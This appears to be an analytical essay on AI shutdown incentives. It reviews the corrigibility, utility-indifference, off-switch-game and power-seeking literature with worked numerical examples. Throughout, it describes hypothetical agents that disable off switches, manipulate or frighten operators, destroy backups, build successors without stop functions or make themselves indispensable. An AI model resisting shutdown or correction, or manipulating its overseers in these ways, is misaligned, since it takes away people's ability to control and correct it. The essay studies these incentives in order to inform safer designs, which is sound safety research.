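The model universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the action and the current state determine the region's next state. The agent also has a pool of resources, such as energy or technology, which it divides among the regions. The actions available in a region depend on the resources allocated there, and actions can consume or produce resources. The regions affect each other only through this pool. The agent scores each region's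 final state and picks the plan with the highest total score.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's score. They define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action there that produces new resources and eventually replaces any it uses, much as solar panels recover the energy used to make them. If the new resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every optimal plan includes some resource-producing action in the region (Theorem 2). This also holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to its score (Theorem 3).

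The paper's toy example is a universe of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares only about region A, which contains two 0s, and not about region B, which contains a 1 and a 0. Using A alone, it can burn one bit to flip the other and end with one 1. If it burns both bits in B, it can flip both bits in A and end with two 1s. It therefore burns B, which would harm anyone who lives there.

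Shutdown fits less well into this model. Every plan has to end with the action HALT in all regions, and the value of a history is the value of its final state. The agent therefore values only the state of the universe when the agent stops. If nothing changes after the halt, as in the universe of bits, this is much like caring about the long-run future, because the final state lasts forever. But if the world kept changing, the agent would have the same incentive as the Hopper robot that threw itself forward just before the time limit.

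Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that self-preservation is "awkward" to analyse here, because the agent stands outside the physics of its universe. As a crude patch, they suggest that certain states of certain regions could permanently remove all the agent's useful actions. In the example above, the agent would then lose 2 points if it "died" at the start, 1 point if it died after flipping the first bit in A, and none if it died after flipping both. The losses are this large because nobody else in this universe can flip the remaining bits.

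### What the agent loses by stopping

For any objective that ranks complete trajectories, the loss from shutdown is:

expected utility if the agent keeps running − expected utility if it stops

If the shutdown comes without warning, everything up to that point is the same on both sides and cancels out. For a whole-history sum, this leaves the following difference, added up over every later step t:

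expected w(t) with the agent running − expected w(t) without it

Under a while-running objective, the second term is always zero. The widget example gives these figures for a shutdown at the end of day 4:

| After the agent stops | Loss, while-running | Loss, whole-history |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, and production ends | 18 | 18 |
| The agent had warning and serviced the machine | 18 | 7 |
| A replacement makes three widgets a day | 18 | 0 |
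| A replacement makes four widgets a day | 18 | −6 |
| A replacement uses the machine to make nails | 18 | 18 |

Warning of a shutdown reduces the loss from it only for the whole-history agent. Operators who want such an agent to accept shutdown could therefore give it notice, but the agent could also use that time to prepare in ways they might dislike.

A replacement that produces the same output from day 5 removes the whole-history agent's loss, but only if the agent is confident that the replacement will arrive. Suppose it puts the chance at 80%. If it does nothing, it expects to lose 20% of 18 widgets, or 3.6. Servicing the machine means making one fewer widget on day 4 but saves twelve if no replacement comes, which cuts the expected loss to 2.2. The agent will service the machine unless it is more than 11/12 (about 92%) sure that the replacement will arrive.

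The replacement also has to be good at achieving the agent's own objective. The owners may be happy with a replacement that makes nails, but the widget-maker scores it the same as an idle factory. The replacement case is therefore reassuring for routine maintenance and upgrades, where the new system pursues the same goal as the old one. But people most need an off switch when an agent has the wrong goal, and a replacement with the right goal may then be worth very little to the agent it replaces.

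The loss of −6 in the table is correct only if the agent must be shut down to make room for its better replacement. If it could hand over the work and sit idle, staying on would also lead to 33 widgets, and the loss from shutdown would be zero. We can derive a general rule from the framework in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), which describes each plan by the probabilities it gives to the final outcomes and values an agent's position by the best plan available. After shutdown, only one set of probabilities is left. If a running agent can produce the same set by doing nothing, running is worth at least as much as stopping.

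A negative loss therefore requires some difference between being idle and being off. For example, suppose the widget-maker's processor overheats whenever it is on. If it stays on after day 4, there is a 30% chance of a fire that destroys every widget and ends production, leaving a total of zero. Staying on is worth 70% of 27, or 18.9, while servicing the machine and stopping is worth 20, so the whole-history agent does slightly better by stopping. The while-running agent values stopping at only 9, so it stays on.

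An agent that expects to make harmful mistakes is in a similar position if it can't identify the mistakes itself. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes robots that aim to realise human values but are unsure what those values are. He argues that such a robot benefits from being switched off, because it understands that a human will press the switch to stop it from acting against those values. His argument depends on the human pressing the switch at the right times.

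### What the agent arranges beforehand

Even if an agent accepts that it will stop, a whole-history objective gives it preferences between the different worlds it could leave behind. We can measure how much it gains by arranging things:

expected utility if it stops after making arrangements − expected utility if it stops without making them

For the widget-maker this is 20 − 9 = 11, and its loss from shutdown falls by the same amount. An agent that doesn't resist shutdown may have no interest in what happens next, or it may already have secured what it wants. Its operators can't tell which from its lack of resistance alone.

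This also applies to designs that remove the loss in other ways, such as a compensating utility function that takes effect when somebody presses the button. Even if such a design makes the agent indifferent to the button, the agent may still have a reason to influence what happens afterward, depending on what the new function counts.

Omohundro's chess robot illustrates how resisting shutdown and preparing for it can substitute for each other. If the robot's goal is that somebody wins chess games using its methods, each working copy makes the original less important. A robot with a hundred copies on other machines might let its owner turn it off. If the goal is that this particular robot wins, copies can't replace it, although they might help protect it.

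An agent could also build a successor more capable than itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss this in the case of agents that "satisfice", which means accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. They warn that building a powerful goal-directed sub-agent is a surefire way to get a good enough result. So an agent with a modest standard of success could still build a dangerous successor, because delegation may be an easy way to meet that standard.

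Humans will often choose who takes over. Suppose the owners of the widget factory are deciding between a successor that would make three widgets a day and one that would use the machine for nails. The difference is 18 widgets over the remaining six days. The whole-history agent would give up nearly as much to influence that decision as the while-running agent would give up to stay on. It might write an honest report on the two candidates, but it might also conceal the widget-making candidate's faults or leave instructions that make the machine hard to use for anything but widgets.

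An upcoming shutdown also makes plans that nobody can undo more attractive to the agent. A running agent can leave its arrangements flexible because it can repair them when they fail, but it can't do this after shutdown. If the owners might later convert the machine, for example, a padlock on it is worth more to an agent that won't be there to object. A whole-history agent with a faulty objective could therefore do more lasting damage in the days before a scheduled shutdown than in an ordinary week.

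This assumes that the agent judges the future by the objective it has now. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* writes such an objective as E[Σ V_t0(s_t)], where V_t0 scores the state of the world at every later time by the values the agent held at the starting time, t0. The paper behind the post, Southan, Ward and Semler's *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. Even if this is right about rationality in general, an agent that ranks complete trajectories by V_t0 will count a change of goal, or a successor with a different goal, as a loss whenever it leads to a worse world by that measure.

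### Fetching the coffee

Russell's lecture slides give the best-known argument for resisting shutdown. The robot has to bring the coffee, it can't do that if it is dead, and so it has to disable its off-switch. Russell writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the machine acts because it is pursuing the objective we gave it and knows that it will fail if it is switched off, so the argument doesn't involve a survival instinct.

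*Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a stronger version from Russell's online debate with the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun. Russell describes a decision problem in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human may switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. He says the agent will necessarily press the button, however small the probability that the human will switch it off.

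To compare this with the replacement case, let p be the chance that somebody switches the robot off on its way to the coffee. In those cases, let a be the chance that the robot would have succeeded if left alone, and r the chance that the coffee arrives anyway. If the objective is that coffee arrives, disabling the switch raises the chance of success by:

p × (a − r)

Russell's case has r = 0, so any positive p gives the robot a reason to disable the switch. An objective that counts only what happens while the robot is running has the same effect, because coffee that arrives after shutdown doesn't count. But if a waiter would bring the coffee just as reliably, a equals r and the gain is zero. When r is between 0 and a, the gain can be too small to justify disabling the switch. If p is 10%, a is 95% and r is 90%, the gain is half a percentage point, which would not be worth it if the attempt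 itself ruined the delivery one time in a hundred.

It is easy to overestimate *a*, because people are more likely to use the switch when something is going wrong. A robot that delivers coffee 95% of the time may have a much lower success rate on the occasions when somebody tries to stop it. If it is about to collide with the waiter, *a* is close to zero, and disabling the switch would make the coffee less likely to arrive.

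The resulting argument is conditional, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares include the condition when they restate Omohundro's reasoning for a system that makes paperclips. They write that such a system has a strong incentive to preserve itself, assuming it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips if somebody destroyed the system. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that claims like this need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means making the goal's fulfilment more likely than it would otherwise be, staying on promotes the arrival of coffee only when a is greater than r.

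I think Russell is right about his example and about many real tasks, since unfinished work often stays unfinished. The condition also offers less protection than it seems to, because an agent with a very ambitious goal will rarely find a human replacement who could do as well.

### When we don't know the goal

The coffee argument starts from a known goal. Omohundro and others extend it to agents whose goals we don't know, arguing that survival helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this extension with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia.

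Sia's desires assign a score to every way the whole world could be, so they can take into account what happens after Sia is shut down. Gallow draws these scores at random. Every world has the same average score, scores above and below that average are equally likely, and one world's score gives no information about another's. He proves that for any two available acts, Sia is just as likely to prefer the first as the second (Proposition 3). This means that in a single choice, Sia is as likely to prefer allowing shutdown as preventing it. Every set of desires on which shutdown is a loss has an equally likely counterpart on which it is an equal gain.

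The result changes when Sia faces a series of choices. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes, with values drawn independently from the same distribution, the first has a one in ten chance of being the best, so Sia will wait on day 1 nine times out of ten. If shutdown leads to a single outcome and staying on keeps nine others available, the example seems to support Omohundro after all. Later theorems about randomly drawn rewards develop the same idea.

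Gallow replies that a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, the same choice comes up again. If the game is limited to ten rounds, Sia has eleven possible plans: stop at one of the ten rounds, or never stop. Ten of these start by pulling the trigger, so a Sia that is equally likely to adopt any plan has about a 91% chance of playing in the first round. An agent might likewise accept work that will probably get it switched off, because the work opens up more possibilities if it survives.

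He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because of the time it would take. Similarly, avoiding shutdown may be useful to an agent without being rational to pursue, because resisting has drawbacks. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related point that a state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

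The weakest part of Gallow's argument, when applied to real agents, is the random choice of desires. He acknowledges the worry that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, but sets it aside. Developers usually build agents to improve on what would happen without them, so if training gives an agent the intended goal, shutdown in the middle of a task will tend to be a loss by the agent's own measure. Random desires also almost rule out indifference to being replaced. The widget-maker cares only about the total, so it is exactly indifferent between a world where it makes 27 widgets and one where a replacement finishes the job. Sia gives those two worlds unrelated scores, so it will almost never be indifferent between them.

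Gallow does concede one of the traditional claims. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires is better unless Sia values the outcome of a with new desires more than the outcomes of both a and b with its current ones. If we draw these three values independently from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Gallow accepts that Sia may therefore be unlikely to let us shut it down in order to change its desires. In the widget factory example, this change is the replacement that makes nails.

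Tarsney, who wrote partly in reply to Gallow, concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he proves that no measure of power of the relevant kind can rank every set of options, so we often can't use power to predict what an agent will do. He thinks predictions are safer for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Such an agent could bring about almost any outcome, including whatever would follow its shutdown, so for most goals it would lose something by stopping. It might still stop willingly if it could first build a successor with the same goal and power, but then its operators would gain nothing by switching it off.

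## What being switched off is worth in shutdown-button and off-switch models

In the widget factory, what the agent loses by stopping depends on what its objective counts. A designer can also choose directly how much being off is worth to the agent. One well-known model sets that value equal to what the agent would have got by continuing. Another sets it to zero, and a more recent proposal makes being off the agent's only goal. Each choice involves some assumption about the world after the agent stops, though some papers discuss this more than others.

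### Two utility functions and a button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. In the paper's model, the agent takes an action a₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a final action a₂. Because the agent still acts after the press, for example by powering down properly or ignoring the button, shutdown comes after a₂ rather than at the press.

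The programmers write two utility functions. The normal utility function, U_N, is a first attempt at describing what they want, and it may be wrong. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down. In the simplest version, U_S assigns one value to shutting down and a lower value to anything else. The agent maximises U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button and U_S if somebody does.

The size of the higher value makes no difference to an agent that has only U_S, but it matters a great deal once the agent can compare it with U_N. Suppose an agent that works normally expects 10 from U_N if it keeps running, and the chance of a press is 50%. It could talk the programmers out of pressing, which cuts the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Either way, the effort reduces what it expects from U_N if it keeps running to 9.

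| Value of shutting down after a press | Work normally | Discourage the press | Provoke the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Soares and colleagues prove the general result that an agent will accept a loss to prevent the button press if the value of being switched off is too low, and to cause the press if the value is too high. A value of 10 works here because it matches what the agent expects from carrying on, but that expectation changes as the agent runs. If the agent wins the lottery, for example, it expects more from U_N than before and has a reason to keep going.

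### What the correction term cancels

To keep the two cases level, Soares and colleagues adapt a technique by Stuart Armstrong called utility indifference. They add a correction to the shutdown utility, recalculated for each possible first action:

f(a₁) = expected U_N if nobody presses − expected U_S if somebody presses

After a press, the agent gets U_S + f(a₁). On average the two U_S terms cancel, leaving the expected U_N without a press. Each first action is therefore worth the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. In the table's example, working normally scores 10 and the other two actions score 9, whatever the value of shutting down. The correction f(a₁) doesn't depend on a₂, so after a press the agent still chooses its final action by U_S and shuts down.

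U_S has to describe more than the agent's own hardware, because the agent might leave a successor running. Soares and colleagues let U_S also depend on the first action, so that it can penalise an agent for building something that ignores shutdown commands. U_S therefore partly scores the world after the agent's last action.

However, the correction term stops that score from affecting the first action. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose adding a stop function lowers U_N by one point. Without the stop function, the machinery keeps running after someone presses the shutdown button, and U_S is −1,000 instead of 0.

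| Software | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stop function | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Without stop function | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop function because the correction compensates it for the entire penalty. Soares and colleagues show that the agent would leave it out no matter how small the saving or how large the penalty (Theorem 6).

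So even a U_S that fully describes the aftermath influences only what the agent does after the press. Until then, the agent behaves like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will ever press the button. This is true even with a whole-history U_N. Suppose the widget-maker has one, along with the correction term, and the owners may press the button at the end of day 4. Servicing the machine that day would mean making one fewer widget in a run that the agent treats as certain to continue, so it makes the widget. It also has no reason to padlock the machine or hide a successor in case of a press. But if the easiest way to make widgets involves a successor with no off switch, the agent will make no effort to avoid leaving one behind.

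Acting as though no press will come also leads to odder behaviour. In another example from *Corrigibility*, U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the toss, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected U_N given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that people would press the button for it.

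Soares and colleagues conclude that the shutdown problem remains open, and they treat writing U_S as a separate difficulty. If somebody presses the button while an agent is constructing a building, releasing the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building could keep parts of the agent active for days. An agent told to preserve its off switch above all else might waste resources checking it repeatedly. A later post, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, describes the same set-up as an "on-goal" and an "off-goal". It suggests that the off-goal presumably includes shutting down the agent's tools and children, but treats this as "flavor text". That is reasonable in a discussion of how to combine the goals, but the content of the off-goal determines what the agent tries to leave behind.

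### Zero as a baseline

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns Russell's proposal for robots that are unsure about the human values they serve into a simple game. A robot considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action gives the human a utility of U_a, which the human knows and the robot doesn't, and switching off gives zero.

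This zero is the human's utility when the robot is switched off, and the human is still there after the robot stops. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set it to zero "without loss of generality", since adding the same number to every outcome wouldn't change anybody's choices. U_a is therefore how much better or worse the world is if the robot acts than if it is off. This zero resembles the reward in reinforcement learning's terminal state, but that reward stays at zero when the same number is added to the other rewards.

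Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average. If the robot defers, a rational human allows the action in the good case and switches the robot off in the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Suppose instead that switching the robot off leaves the world at −5 rather than 0, perhaps because it abandons a job half done. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4.

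| World with the robot off | Act without asking | Switch itself off | Defer to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| −5 | −2 | −5 | 4 |

We can restore the zero in the second row by adding 5 to every outcome. The action is then worth +15 or −15, acting is worth 3, and deferring is worth 9. The differences between the options stay the same. Changing only "off" back to zero would be a mistake, because it would ignore the loss from abandoning the job.

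The robot does best by deferring in both rows. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a rational human never does better by bypassing the switch, and does strictly worse if it thinks the action could turn out good or bad (Theorem 1). The human's decision gives the robot useful information about whether the action is good.

What happens after shutdown matters more when the human is unreliable. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 14e when "off" is worth 0 and 4 − 15e when "off" is worth −5. At e = 0.5, when the human's choice is no better than a coin toss, deferring is worth −1 in the first case and −3.5 in the second. The robot then does best to switch itself off in the first case and to act without asking in the second, disabling the switch if necessary. Its beliefs about the action and the human are the same in both cases,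 so the difference comes entirely from the state of the world after shutdown.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people rarely get important decisions wrong, and find the same division. When deferring isn't worthwhile, the robot switches itself off if it expects the action to be worse than being off, and otherwise goes ahead. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

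The game lasts for one decision, and nothing the robot does can change what the world would be like with it off, so the game can't represent a robot that prepares for its own shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

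### When the robot misreads what the human wants

The argument for deferring assumes the robot has the right kind of uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programming error makes the robot wrong about the human's reward. In the paper's games, a safe action gives the human 1 and a risky one gives either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and believes the risky action gives 2 or 54.

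The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, because both of the values it considers possible are greater than 1. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which averages to 2.5 per game. No other outcome gives the human more than 2, so the human loses overall on average. Adding an off state worth zero doesn't help, because the robot believes carrying on is worth at least 2, whatever it learns from the human's instructions.

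If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the human can earn 1 from each of the nine robots in ten that work and 0 by switching off the faulty one, for an average of 0.9. This assumes that switching a robot off is worth 0 to the human. If it were worth x instead, the average would be 0.9 + 0.1x, so the button would be worth having as long as x was above −9.

The faulty robot causes losses again if it can avoid the situation in which the button works. Carey tries to prevent this by changing what the robot itself gets for being off:

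- With a large reward for shutting down, even a working robot shuts down, and the human gets nothing.
- With a reward equal to what the robot would expect once it reached the button, the result depends on whether avoiding the button costs it slightly or benefits it slightly. It might benefit, for example, by putting the button's hardware to another use.
- With a reward that always keeps it exactly indifferent, the theory often doesn't determine what it does.

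Since none of these values is satisfactory, Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. He adds that the system must have no incentive to remove the module.

### Subagents and indispensable agents

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models what follows a shutdown request more explicitly. In its model, the agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent acts again. A variable S then records whether the system and any subagents have shut down. An agent that stops acting when asked therefore doesn't count as shut down if a subagent it built earlier is still running.

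They treat zero as a "neutral" level of human utility, which the modeller can place wherever the required standard lies, and they call an agent beneficial if it leaves the human at zero or above on average. They prove that an agent is beneficial if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the system and its subagents shut down.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse.
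- Caution: if the agent were shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least zero.

The caution condition sets a minimum standard for the world after shutdown, which rules out cases where an agent makes itself indispensable. In the bad case from the off-switch example, letting the agent carry on leaves the human at −20. If the agent has already arranged things so that switching it off would leave the human at −25, perhaps by becoming the only system able to run the power grid, a vigilant human will let it carry on. The human then ends up at −20, even though the agent hasn't disobeyed or deceived anyone.

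Applying the test requires deciding what counts as neutral. Suppose a hospital's patients were at −5 before a robot arrived. If the robot can be switched off and leave them at −5, it has done no damage, but it fails the test unless the modeller moves the zero point to −5.

Carey and Everitt also use the model to assess utility indifference. Their shutdown utility is 0 if everything is off and −k if anything is still running, where k is large. This utility covers subagents but ignores the rest of the world, so it is the same whether the site is safe or the half-finished building has collapsed. They show that utility indifference can still produce obedient and beneficial agents, but only if the agent can always shut everything down, whatever it has done before, and caution has no downside. The agent with the heavy machinery violates the first condition.

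Causal indifference, an alternative that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, handles the machinery better. The agent scores each plan in two imagined cases, one where the request comes and one where it doesn't, and ignores its own influence over which case occurs. It therefore has no incentive to cause or prevent the request, but it does have an incentive to improve the outcome if the request comes. With the earlier figures, the software with a stop function scores 99 + 0 = 99 and the software without one scores 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the agent adds the stop function. It also has no reason to build the arm in the coin example, because imagining that nobody presses the button leaves the coin as likely to land tails as before.

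Neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep the human properly informed. Carey and Everitt give an example in which both kinds of agent manipulate the overseer for a small gain, leaving the human worse off than if the agent had shut down. Their own algorithm imposes the three conditions directly, which they admit is hard. Two of these, vigilance and caution, depend on what the human really values, and a designer who knew that could build an agent to maximise it instead.

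### Agents whose only goal is to be off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an agent the single final goal of being shut down, and getting it to work by putting obstacles between it and that goal. For example, the operators could lock a shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and offer the agent access in exchange for completing tasks. If the agent learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of using the skill on anyone else. Martin, Everitt and Hutter's agent with negative rewards also seeks its own end, but in Goldstein and Robinson's proposal the designers try to choose which dangerous ability enables the agent to shut itself down.

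Goldstein and Robinson argue that giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down avoids a problem they call entrenchment. An agent that wants a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it may use ever more resources counting them or making more. An agent that wants to shut down can't do anything further once it succeeds. It also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because if it is thinking, it is still running.

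Giving an agent the goal of shutting down works well if the goal is only to stop. If the goal is to remain off, success depends on whether people turn the agent back on later, when it can't respond. The agent may not know whether they would, so it may try to prevent a restart before it presses the button.

Suppose the agent can press the button today, with a 10% chance that somebody eventually restarts it. If it first spends a week destroying its backups, the chance of a restart falls to 1%, but there is a 5% chance that the operators catch it and keep it running permanently.

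| Goal | Press today | Destroy the backups first |
|---|---|---|
| To stop | 100% | 95% |
| To remain off | 90% | 94% |

An agent that only wants to stop will press the shutdown button immediately, but one that wants to remain off will first destroy its backups and might also act against the people who could rebuild it.

Goldstein and Robinson worry more about temporary shutdown than permanent shutdown. An agent that expects to be switched back on might set up cyber defences beforehand so that nobody can permanently disable it while it is off, especially if it also has another goal, such as making paperclips. They suggest that an agent seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to entrench itself. Such an agent does have less reason to defend against being disabled, but it also has a reason to prevent anyone from reviving it.

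They discuss two related dangers in their notes. An agent that feared it would get only one attempt at shutdown might try to disempower humanity first. An agent that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure none survived. They respond to the first danger by arguing that a simple attempt at shutdown is more likely to succeed than one that starts with a fight, and that humans who notice the fight coming can let the agent shut down immediately. That is a good answer if the agent only wants to stop, but if it wants to remain off, the humans would also have to convince it that they won't turn it back on.

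Making the goal an event also creates problems. Goldstein and Robinson note that training might accidentally produce an agent that wants to shut down as many times as possible, which would give it a reason to get itself restarted. The agent might instead learn to value pressing the button, and disconnect the button so that it could press it and keep running.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) similarly proposes making shutdown the agent's primary goal and useful work a secondary one, to pursue if it can't shut down. He suggests combining the two versions of the goal, so that the agent aims to shut itself down by pressing the button. The agent then couldn't achieve its goal by pressing a disconnected button or by blowing up the world. He also wants the agent to stop "gracefully and quickly", because it might otherwise delay to arrange ideal conditions, or release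 other AI systems to make sure it had really shut down. In the example above, a penalty of one percentage point for each day's delay would reduce the value of destroying the backups from 94% to 87%, so the agent would press the button today.

The operators' behaviour matters too. Conitzer asks whether people would respond to a shutdown by turning the system back on with stronger barriers, and repeat this until the barriers were strong enough to keep a dangerous system working. This would defeat the purpose of the failsafe. It would also make a restart more likely, which would give any agent that wanted to stay off more reason to prevent one.

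An agent whose goal ends at shutdown, like the one with negative rewards, has no reason to protect anyone else from what happens afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson consider an agent that has to make paperclips before it can be shut down, and that builds subagents to help, which may not seek shutdown themselves. They expect it to build safe ones, since it would have the same worries about unpredictable behaviour as human designers. But human designers care about harm in general, whereas this agent has a reason to care only about harm that might interfere with its own shutdown, so it has no reason to prevent a subagent from going wrong a week after it shuts down.

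The same gap makes manipulation more worrying, since the agent may find it easier to frighten its operators into switching it off than to do its job. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a "slow shutdown", which first cuts the agent's computing power until it can't speed up the process, so that misbehaving is a less effective way to get shut down than working. They regard early failures as a safe way to learn how to build better barriers. But those failures are safe only if they are mild, and the agent has no reason of its own to keep them mild if a worse threat would get it switched off sooner.

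Even a shutdown that goes as the agent intends can be bad for people. Conitzer describes a powerful system that spends a long time unable to reach its button, while people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. Then it finds a way to shut itself down. Carey and Everitt's caution condition would rule that system out, but the goal of shutting down gives the agent no reason to meet that condition.

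## Power-seeking theorems: shutdown states that pay once or forever

In button and off-switch models, the designer can set how much the agent values being off. When nobody knows what an agent will end up valuing, another approach is to count how many of its possible goals would lead it to avoid shutdown. The best-known result of this kind is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019).

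### Counting the places an agent could end up

In the model behind the theorems, a goal assigns a reward to each state of the environment, and the agent collects that reward at every step it spends in the state. Shutdown is a terminal state, but the agent keeps collecting that state's reward forever.

We can confirm this from the value Turner and colleagues calculate for the terminal state. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the terminal state is worth ½ × 1/(1 − γ) on average, which is the average reward of ½ received at every step forever. When γ is 0.95, this is 10, whereas receiving the reward only once would be worth 0.5 on average. The textbook terminal state, by contrast, always gives zero reward.

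Suppose a robot stands at a junction with four exits. One leads to the shutdown state, and the others lead to rooms A, B and C, where it can stay indefinitely. It maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited run, so it goes to the place with the highest reward and stays there. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four places. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, so the robot shuts down under six of the 24 possible goals and avoids shutdown under the other 18.

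The general argument doesn't depend on these numbers. If a goal makes shutdown the best place to end up, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and room A makes room A the best place instead. Different goals stay different after the exchange, so at least as many goals favour room A as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any choice of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards lead an average-reward agent to end up somewhere else as lead it to end up in shutdown (Corollary 6.14). If there are at least two other places to stay, the rearrangements that lead elsewhere can outnumber those that lead to shutdown.

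The corollary applies to any single state in which the agent can stay. The robot also ends up in room A under only six of the 24 goals. But it can cross room A on its way to somewhere else, whereas it can't pass through shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown completely to end up anywhere else. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-reward agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

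This result arises because shutdown is a single state, while staying on lets the robot choose among several rooms. It doesn't depend on shutdown having a low reward. If there were only one room, half of the goals would favour shutdown. Adding a constant to every reward, including shutdown's, wouldn't change any choice. But if shutdown gave its reward only once, its average reward over an unlimited run would be zero, and the robot would avoid it under all 24 goals.

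### Swapping two rewards

Real agents may not behave optimally, and training influences which goals they have. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the counting argument to many other ways of making decisions. Their argument applies when rearranging the rewards can redirect the agent's choice. If n rearrangements each turn a choice of shutdown into a choice to avoid it, then at least n times as many goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown as to choose it.

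*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies this to an agent that has learned a goal in training. It assumes that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal for which its behaviour in training was optimal. Several goals usually fit that behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

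Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a situation it never met in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to more unfamiliar states, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Because all these states are new to the agent, we can swap their rewards and still have a goal that fits everything it did in training.

The proof exchanges the shutdown state's reward with the reward of a state that the agent can keep revisiting. Suppose γ is 0.95, shutdown has a reward of 0.9, and the other state has a reward of 0.05. The agent can reach this other state at the next step and return to it every second step after that, earning nothing in between. With discounting, its visits add up to:

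1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.26

Staying on is therefore worth 0.05 × 10.26, or about 0.51. Krakovna and Kramar count the shutdown reward once, so shutting down is worth 0.9 and the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutting down is worth 0.05 and staying on is worth 0.9 × 10.26, or about 9.23, so the agent stays on.

The swap works whenever the discounted number of visits is greater than 1. If the agent originally chose shutdown even though it would receive the other state's reward more than once, shutdown must have had the higher reward. The swap moves that higher reward to the state the agent can visit repeatedly. With n such states, every goal under which the agent chooses shutdown has n counterparts under which it doesn't, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, or at least 90% when n is 9.

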